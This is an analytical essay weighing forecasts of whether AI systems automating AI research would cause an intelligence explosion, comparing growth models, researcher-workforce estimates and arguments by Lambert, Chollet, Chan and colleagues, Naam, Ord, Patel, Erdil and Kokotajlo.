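In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI tests, argued that science advances linearly even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. The number of scientists rose about tenfold in 50 years of the twentieth century, but Chollet judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. The first researchers in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy, so later researchers need more effort to achieve less.

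Chollet illustrated this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each, and choose the most important set of remaining discoveries they can make with that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

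Chollet then modelled an AI that does AI research. Everything it learns makes it faster, but each discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the last. If that fraction is a half, all its discoveries together can never be worth more than twice the first. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress slows toward zero. The AI could make linear progress if its compute grew exponentially.

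This result depends heavily on how quickly discoveries lose value. Chollet said he had no data on this. Even the simulated scores don't fall by a fixed fraction, since the second researcher's is 61% below the first's but the third's is only 21% below the second's. If the AI's speed is proportional to what it has learned, and the value of discoveries declines in proportion to 1/√n (so the hundredth is worth a tenth of the first), the gain in speed exactly offsets the loss in value, and progress is linear without extra compute. If value declines more slowly, progress accelerates. Chollet also allows for exponential progress early on if enough big discoveries are left, and an intelligence explosion requires only such a period.

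Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the better science understands intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. He called this the complexity brake. Lambert quotes a Wikipedia passage that supports the idea with patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since, but grants that this may be an extreme case. Chollet dismisses rising patent counts as merely a measure of how many people work in a field, and a falling count per person is also a poor measure of how fast knowledge grows.

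In Lambert's version of the brake, a change to any one part of an AI system makes less difference to the whole with every layer added. GPT-4 was a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while ChatGPT now also needs search, code execution and memory.

The best evidence for this older view comes from computing. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with performance in several fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting, and found that performance rose linearly only when computing power grew exponentially. In chess and Go, part of this pattern comes from the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. The scale can't explain the weather result, because forecast errors are measured in ordinary units such as degrees.

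### Linear on which scale?

Lambert does not say on which scale progress will be linear. This makes the forecast hard to test, because recent progress is roughly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index but exponential in METR's time horizons. Lambert probably wouldn't accept the index as the deciding measure, having called such single scores both useful and "massively flawed".

The most sensible reading is that capability will rise linearly while inputs grow exponentially. That fits Lambert's description of AI in September 2026 as "a tool to sustain progress in the face of exponential costs". It also fits a summary by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who discussed the subject with Lambert at the 2025 conference. According to Lambert, Greenblatt said that better engineering tools will roughly offset the growing difficulty of scaling compute. Lambert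 agreed but thought complexity would slow progress further.

AI's contribution could be large without showing on the index. Ho and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 26-fold each year. If training compute only doubled each year, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 13-fold instead of about sixfold to keep up that growth, so algorithmic progress would need to be about 40% faster. AI could supply all of that extra speed, and the index would still rise at the same rate as before.

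Measuring how long a given advance takes avoids having to choose a scale, and recent evidence of this kind counts somewhat against Lambert's view. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Lambert expects AI to help most with well-defined tasks, and the doubling could be a one-time increase rather than the start of a continuing acceleration.

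### A slower pace or no acceleration

Friction can slow AI self-improvement without preventing an explosion, if the percentage of effort lost stays constant. If automated researchers waste half their effort in the growth model of the previous section, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about nine months instead of six, and ten doublings take 4.4 years instead of 2.9. Each doubling still comes sooner than the one before.

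Rationing compute may be a loss of this kind. If people always give AI researchers a fifth of the compute they could use, progress is slower but still accelerates in the same way. To stop the acceleration, people would have to reduce that share as the AI got better.

Repeated work among agents can slow progress more, because it gets worse as the workforce grows. In the model, repetition lowers λ. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.3 while β stayed at 0.4, the returns to research effort, r, would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and progress would no longer accelerate. The complexity brake raises β, which also lowers r. Lambert says that losses grow with the number of agents, and losses of that kind could stop progress from accelerating. But Lambert doesn't estimate how fast they grow, so r could be above or below 1.

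If r is below 1, steady progress doesn't require a lucky balance between AI's help and rising difficulty. Fully automated research on fixed compute would gradually slow down, but companies keep buying chips, and more chips can run more AI researchers. In the same model, growth then settles at a steady rate:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of compute

With r at two-thirds, efficiency eventually quadruples each time compute doubles. If compute keeps growing exponentially, effective compute does too, and capability rises linearly in Ho and colleagues' model. That would make Lambert's forecast plausible even with automated researchers. But Lambert doubts that companies can keep spending the same share of their compute on research as the total rises, especially if they go public and face closer scrutiny of their finances. If that share falls, progress could be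 slower than linear.

The limit on what AI can automate would also end the acceleration, but only if people's share of the work is permanent.

### Whether the frictions last

A reader commenting on Interconnects asked whether the friction in Lambert's analogy with Amdahl's law is fixed or just today's bottleneck. The supply of tasks looks like a temporary bottleneck. One person cannot think of 400 good tasks a day, but this limits AI only when it is used as a research tool. If AI can choose research questions itself, some agents can set tasks for others. Lambert says the models will soon have the same problem, but gives little reason for thinking so. The tendency of similar models to repeat each other's ideas and the time that experiments take seem more likely to be lasting frictions, because both would also affect automated researchers.

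Lambert also predicts that the politics of compute will never go away, but this depends on people's choices. A company with good evidence that AI uses research compute better than its staff would have a strong reason to give AI more of that compute, particularly if its competitors had already done so.

People may keep making some judgements for longer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was on the same podcast as O'Neill. According to Zhang's summary, he expects the last part of the work left to people to be deciding what they want from a model, and says post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. The need for human judgement is a good reason to expect people to stay involved in making products, but it is less of an obstacle to making a model better at AI research, where experiments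 can settle more of the questions.

### Lambert's view since the summer of 2026

Lambert now expects AI to automate more of the work, but still reaches the same conclusion. In October 2025, Lambert thought it would take three to seven years to automate research engineers, the people who implement and test ideas, and did not expect AI to fully automate researchers within five to ten years. By September 2026, Lambert accepted that designing and testing experiments would soon become ten times faster. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, published in October 2026, Lambert called it reasonable to predict that AI would automate pretraining research (work on the main training run) in two to three years, at least for choosing data and designing current kinds of networks.

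This concession is significant because in 2025 Lambert had called data research the foundation of algorithmic progress and doubted that AI could easily do it. Lambert also now expects the cost of a given level of AI to fall almost exponentially, perhaps faster than it has recently, though the easiest savings should run out within a few years. If the cost does fall faster, algorithmic efficiency would improve more quickly for a while, even on Lambert's account.

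Lambert thinks hypotheses and intuition will still come from people. Much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, and Lambert expects human understanding to improve only slightly however good the tools become. Other specialists disagree about how long relying on people will hold research back. Asked when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive, Schulman said about two years. O'Neill said five to ten, because people would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next.

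Lambert is also openly unsure. Employees at the leading companies became much more worried about AI during 2026, and Lambert suspects this was due more to watching thousands of agents at work than to secret breakthroughs. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who leans towards somewhat faster progress, told Lambert in a September podcast that the measurements OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. A foundational breakthrough of the kind that takes imagination would change Lambert's mind.

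## The case for an intelligence explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion accept that most of Lambert's frictions are real, but think a research workforce made of software could grow faster than the frictions do. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, give the fullest recent version of this argument.

### A workforce that builds its successors

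In an intelligence explosion, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which increases the effective number of researchers. This larger workforce then builds AI that is more capable or cheaper to run, which expands the workforce again.

Chan and colleagues show how much extra researchers could matter by imagining the loss of existing ones. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. The comparison is helpful but not symmetrical, because a company with ten times as many researchers would have some of them waiting for chips, whereas one that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would have chips sitting idle.

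Chan and colleagues think AI research could take off in a way that chip design has not, because AI would do a growing share of the research. Each advance would then speed up more of the work that leads to the next. They estimate that once AI does all of the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

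The evidence is that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, the price would take between eight months and just over two years to fall a hundredfold. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so better software alone would take longer to achieve the same reduction.

AI companies also have good reasons to automate their own research before other kinds of work. This research is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies have more data on it than anyone else. A company that succeeded would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

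Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They start from today's pace, at which software advances double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Using average historical estimates from three fields of AI research, they find that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

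The 17-month figure depends on a surprisingly high value of λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. Based on the averages, λ is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. However, the calculation leaves out the jump in research when millions of automated researchers first join a few thousand people, which could shorten these times.

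### How many researchers one company could run

The figure of millions comes from dividing a company's daily tokens by the tokens in one person's daily work, a method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025).

They estimated the daily total in two ways. The first used OpenAI's computing capacity for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. The second used ChatGPT's traffic, roughly 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and came to about 20 trillion tokens after allowing for use through other companies' software. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion.

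The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, the chips could support 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same chips could support 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

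Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which compares the chips' computing power with that of the human brain, gives only about 100,000.

All the frontier companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, so even the low estimates are large. But these estimates assume that automated researchers would run on every chip OpenAI has for running models, including those that serve customers. If OpenAI used only a tenth of those chips for automated researchers, the central estimate would fall to 700,000 and the bottom of the interval to 40,000, still four times the staff of all the frontier companies.

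A more serious limitation is that Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do. Seven million copies of a model that can't judge which experiments are worth running would not add up to one automated researcher. The estimate can help readers judge how large the workforce would be once AI can do the whole job, but not predict when that will happen.

### An explosion without new chips

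Sceptics have often objected that AI could not improve its hardware quickly, because new chips take years to design and manufacture. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson responded in their 2025 study for Forethought by asking what would happen if no new chips arrived. They also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two works are not independent support for the same conclusion.

Eth and Davidson note that training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the company could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Both expect the number of copies to reach many millions as training runs grow.

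They guess that such a workforce would shorten the time it takes software efficiency to double from about six months to one or two months. That guess is cautious, because the workforce could be hundreds of times larger than today's, and it allows for a lot of wasted effort. Progress would then accelerate further if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1.

Even if no new chips were needed, experiments would take computing power and each new model would take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient in the past, so automated researchers could keep shortening them. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones. If experiments have to grow along with the final training run, researchers will use the computing power they save to run bigger experiments, not more of them.

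In the faster version of Forethought's toy example, the first doubling of efficiency takes two months and each one after that takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to prevent this, but progress may hit another obstacle first.

### The time between generations

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord looks at the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved version that can help build the next. Ord proves that, however large the gains in each generation, a runaway to infinity by a fixed date can happen only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite total.

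Suppose each generation of AI takes six months. The first new system is ten times as capable as the one before, the second is 100 times as capable as the first, and the factor keeps rising tenfold with each generation. After four generations, or two years, AI would be ten billion times as capable as at the start. That gain is enormous but finite, as is the total gain after any later generation.

Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into one year. Even if each adds only the same small amount of capability, the total grows without limit before the year ends.

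Generation times can also shrink too slowly to produce a runaway. If generations last six months, then three, then two, then one and a half (six months divided by the number of the generation), their lengths still add up to an infinite time.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

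Years of progress could still fit into months. In the example where each generation takes half as long as the last, suppose none can take less than a month. After ten and a half months, a new generation would arrive every month. If each one doubled efficiency, there would be 12 doublings a year instead of the original two, so every year would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace.

Ord finds a similar pattern plausible. Growth would start exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off. Its top speed would depend largely on the shortest possible generation time.

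Training runs can take three months or more, which could severely limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers could keep improving the same model after its main training run, or make training efficient enough to shorten the run. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### AI research compared with mathematics

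Lambert treats AI's success in mathematics as an exception, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects similar success in AI research. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

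Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability.

Patel also argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models smarter, and these are valuable even if nobody can explain why they work.

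Patel also thinks AI researchers have left many combinations of known ideas untried. For example, researchers published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. They already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A persistent AI that knows the whole literature might find others that people have missed. But one famous example is weak evidence of how many such combinations remain, and a combination's promise is much easier to see after it has worked.

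Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can improve without gaming it. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the main training run already has a good measure, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Other tests could include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

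Patel added that methods developed for one measure often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

Wu also said that much of the work is producing the right data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the main training run than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in another field.

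Patel is right that much of AI research has measurable results, but measuring them costs more than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while a company may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether a new method works at full scale. AI could therefore think of promising changes much faster than anyone could test them.

Patel does not think current AI is generally capable. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. AI would not need general ability at the start, because that research would lead to it.

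### How earlier forecasts have fared

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated from past growth in effective compute and concluded that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

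A 2026 review, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, compares Aschenbrenner's date with other forecasts, though the comparison is approximate because their definitions vary. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, while a survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2040. Aschenbrenner's date was still earlier than most, but expert medians had moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years.

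In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a detailed scenario running through 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

At first, AI progress was slower than the AI Futures Project had predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace.

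Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends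 heavily on one uncertain estimate.

Some people who had doubted the scenario now take it more seriously. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied its models in 2025 and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. This makes early dates for automated research more believable. But people were still doing much of the research behind that progress, so it is weak evidence about how fast AI would improve without them.

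The gap between believers and sceptics can also be smaller than it seems. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a debate between Kokotajlo and the more sceptical Ege Erdil by reporting their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's estimate was above 50% and Erdil's was around 20%.

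### Observations and assumptions

The premises of the argument have very different kinds of support.

| Premise | Main support |
|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Observation at leading companies |
| One company could run millions of AI workers | Calculation from its chips, for tasks AI can already do |
| AI will soon do the whole research cycle | Extrapolation from the tasks it completes now |
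| AI labour will grow faster than ideas get harder to find | Estimates from past human research |
| Experiments and training time will not stop the loop | Mixed evidence on experiments, no direct evidence on training time |

The forecast of full automation relies on a trend: the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extend this trend and find that by mid-2028, AI could do research projects lasting several months. But length is only one kind of difficulty. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, and longer tasks do not necessarily require the AI to choose the research question.

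The growth equation is also less certain when the workforce is very large. Economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not apply to so much research labour, since some problems must be solved in sequence however many researchers there are.

Data could be another obstacle. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. In coding and mathematics, developers have got round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Chan and colleagues think the same approach suits AI research, because agents can quickly test whether a change helped. In biology, real-world feedback is slower and more expensive, so AI could become superhuman at AI research well before it does at medicine.

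## The case that automated researchers would not cause an explosion

AI could take over all AI research without causing an explosion. In the growth model, this happens if each advance takes so much more work than the last that even automated researchers can't keep up. Ramez Naam, a science fiction author and technology forecaster who predicted the rise of solar power and batteries early, thinks current data suggest this outcome. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he writes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

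Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress that is incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he doubts that even fully autonomous research would lead to a sudden jump to superintelligence. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026): OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, each gain in capability should add less speed than the last, faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money, and there is no sign yet of an acceleration.

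### Measuring the loop

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and more research produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop.

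If the strength is 0.6, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on until the effect dies out, for a total improvement of 2.5%. If the strength is above 1, each trip round the loop adds more than the one before, and progress accelerates without any more people or chips. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would turn 1% into at most 1.25%.

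Cunningham and colleagues' own rough estimate of the feedback loop's strength is 0.6, where 1 is the level at which it would sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that, since coding agents appeared, each point gained has raised research productivity by about 9%. The loop would need about 15% a point to sustain itself.

We can see where the 15% comes from by following one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. On Ho and colleagues' average figures, a doubling adds about 2.8 points to the index. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, the doubling makes them 27% more productive. But if r, the returns to research effort, is 1.6, the next doubling takes about 53% more research than the last, so it arrives later. If each point made researchers 15% more productive, their productivity would rise by about half, which roughly matches the extra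 research needed.

Estimates of r depend heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If a third of the research budget goes to people, whose numbers have grown about 2.5-fold a year at frontier companies, and the rest to chips, which have grown 3.3-fold a year, then research effort triples every year.

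Estimates of uplift differ just as much. For early 2026, Todd used an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, while the researchers themselves estimated four times. The table shows how much stronger the loop would need to be to cause an explosion in each case, assuming the uplift built up over 14 index points, or about a year of progress.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Shortfall with 1.6-fold uplift | Shortfall with fourfold uplift |
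|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.0 | 7.5 times too weak | 2.5 times too weak |
| Sixfold | 1.6 | 4.6 times too weak | 1.6 times too weak |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 3.6 times too weak | 1.2 times too weak |

The loop's shortfall comes close to Naam's range of 5 to 10 times only with the lower uplift. A tenfold shortfall would require an even smaller uplift, or large losses between what one engineer gets done and what the company learns. With the most favourable inputs, the loop would need to be only about 20% stronger to sustain itself. It falls short in all of these combinations, so Naam's conclusion that the present loop is not self-sustaining is better supported than his estimate of the shortfall.

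The people who work on these models are also cautious about them. In *RSI Simulator*, a web game in which the player runs an AI company, Robinson (2026) warns that such models depend heavily on their parameters. In a July note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and the two halves of the table also differ on this point.

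There are no public data on how much compute AI companies use to run AI systems for their own research. If this input has grown faster than staff and other chips, past advances took more effort than the table assumes, so r is lower and Naam's case is stronger. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

Naam also wrote in September, before METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, mostly because of AI. That estimate counts against his claim that there was no sign of acceleration. It also fits poorly with his loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the long-run growth rate by a quarter at most. But a lasting doubling would need a strength of only 0.5, so the estimate weakens his number more than his view that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

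### What full automation would change

The obvious objection to Naam is that today's measurements of the loop include people, and the limit set by their share of the work would disappear once AI did everything. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per index point has been rising, so today's shortfall may end even before full automation.

If researchers were the only input to research, full automation would make the loop's strength equal r. The table's values of r range from 1.0 to 2.1, so the loop would be at or above the threshold.

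But research also needs experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an input affects research effort in proportion to its share of spending. If labour accounts for a third of spending, doubling the workforce raises research effort by only 26%, and the strength of the loop falls to a third of r, or between 0.3 and 0.7. The loop could therefore fade out even if a company replaced all its researchers with software.

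This is the best reason to think that turning AI from a tool into a researcher isn't enough to cause an explosion. But Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour, and if both fell equally fast, the strength would rise back to r. Whether automated researchers cause an explosion may therefore depend less on how good they are than on how much their discoveries reduce the compute each experiment needs.

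There is some evidence that progress in algorithms depends partly on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the main training run have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier ones. Some of the measured progress may have depended on companies building bigger models, and a company with a fixed number of chips would miss out on that part.

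AI may also be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can make more efficient and half from one it can't. If AI cuts the first half by 90%, a training run that cost $100 million now costs $55 million. Even if AI eliminates the first half, the run still costs $50 million. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where a computer can cheaply check the result, as when it makes a trained model faster to run. New network designs are harder to test. Some improvements also have a limit, since a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

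A growth spurt ends only if AI stays bad at the remaining parts of research. An automated researcher, as people who expect an explosion define it, could work on all of them. Still, a company might reach nearly full automation with AI that is brilliant at half the work and barely adequate at the rest, and then the AI's average ability would be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

### When growth pays for more chips

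The loop described so far runs on a fixed supply of chips, but better AI also earns money, which companies spend on more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technical one. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither loop is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years.

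This is a serious reply to Naam, because a software loop too weak to sustain itself could still be strong enough when revenue feeds it. But this route needs money from customers and investors and chips from factories, so it is slower than one that runs entirely inside a computer. The result also depends on how economists treat work that only people can do. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the standard assumption lets other work make up for such tasks. If these tasks are bottlenecks, adding more AI workers helps less and less. The column argues that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset this, and Davidson and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

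World Commerce Review also notes that explosive growth may take many decades to show if the feedback is only just strong enough, which supports the sceptics' case. In Forethought's simple version of the model, if r is 1.05, each doubling of efficiency takes about 3% less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling every four and a half months, progress would take more than ten years to become ten times as fast. By then efficiency would have doubled 70 times, a gain of about a billion trillion, which is almost certainly more than software improvements can provide. A loop slightly above the threshold would therefore look much like one slightly below it. To get years of progress in months, r has to be well above 1, or automation has to start with a very large jump in the workforce.

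### Slow organisations and work that is hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask how to shorten such delays, including how to make trials faster.

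Someone who expects an explosion can accept nearly all of this. A company doesn't need a clinical trial to change its training code, so slow hospitals and regulators would delay AI's effects on the world without directly slowing AI research. But if customers take a long time to find uses for better models, revenue grows more slowly and so does the supply of chips, which weakens the economic loop.

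Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with checkable answers. In their first trial of open-ended research, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. The team plans to repeat the trial with newer models.

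This gap could limit an explosion even if AI research itself speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make AI useful in the economy. Only the narrow ability has to feed back into research. In the extreme case, AI would keep getting better at improving its own training and at similar work, such as mathematics and coding, but hardly improve at jobs for which good training data are scarce. That could meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion and still leave most workplaces much as they were.

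Patel answers that the results of AI research can be checked, and that AI researchers would then find ways to close the gap between checkable and uncheckable work. But the second claim doesn't follow easily from the first. An AI that learns by trying things and checking the result has no obvious way to learn work whose results nobody can check, even if a million copies think about the problem.

Narayanan goes further in a separate note on Anthropic's measurements of its own automation. The note says that AI now writes nearly all the code for many software teams, but these teams deliver software only moderately faster and still need people. Narayanan expects the same in most knowledge work. Even if AI could do every task that anyone can specify, Narayanan argues, people would still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to describe.

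This is an argument that AI will remain a research tool. It doesn't show that automated researchers would fail to cause an explosion, since by definition they would also do the work in between. Narayanan has another argument that would apply to them. Individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed down. Narayanan thinks AI makes this worse because people who use similar models end up with similar ideas. Lambert expects much the same of parallel agents.

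Narayanan also thinks people should keep doing some of the work so that they stay in control, and suggests that governments could regulate fully closed loops of AI research. If those choices are what prevent an explosion, a company or government could reverse them.

### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a feedback loop running on software alone is possible, but that the evidence for it is too weak to make it likely. The scenario requires enormous gains from a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data before the feedback runs out. Ten years of progress might then take six months. In the November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil gave this scenario a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel's summary uses the 20% figure and gives 2040 as Erdil's median date for full automation.

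Erdil expects AI to keep improving in the meantime, and by the end of 2027 to beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But Erdil doubts that AI will speed up its own improvement, and so expects a long wait for full automation. Without that feedback, AI needs new chips and new data to keep improving, and those take time.

Kokotajlo replied that companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress would then probably speed up a lot. Kokotajlo expects that speedup to remove current weaknesses fairly quickly, such as AI's need for far more data than people need. This argument works if AI can excel at AI research while it still has those weaknesses. But if AI has to learn efficiently from a few expensive experiments to be any good at the research, that weakness has to be overcome before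 the speedup, so the speedup can't be what removes it.

Neither forecast is based on a measurement of the loop, and each allows a substantial chance that the other is right. Patel says the two forecasters agree that their probabilities don't differ hugely and that society needs a plan either way.

### Very capable AI without an explosion

Smith goes further and doubts that discussion of AI safety should centre on an explosion. In the preface to Naam's essay, Smith wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

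The numbers partly support Smith. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year, it would gain about 180 points by 2040. The gain from OpenAI's o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 was only 25. Even at half the recent pace, the gain by 2040 would be several times the gain since reasoning models appeared.

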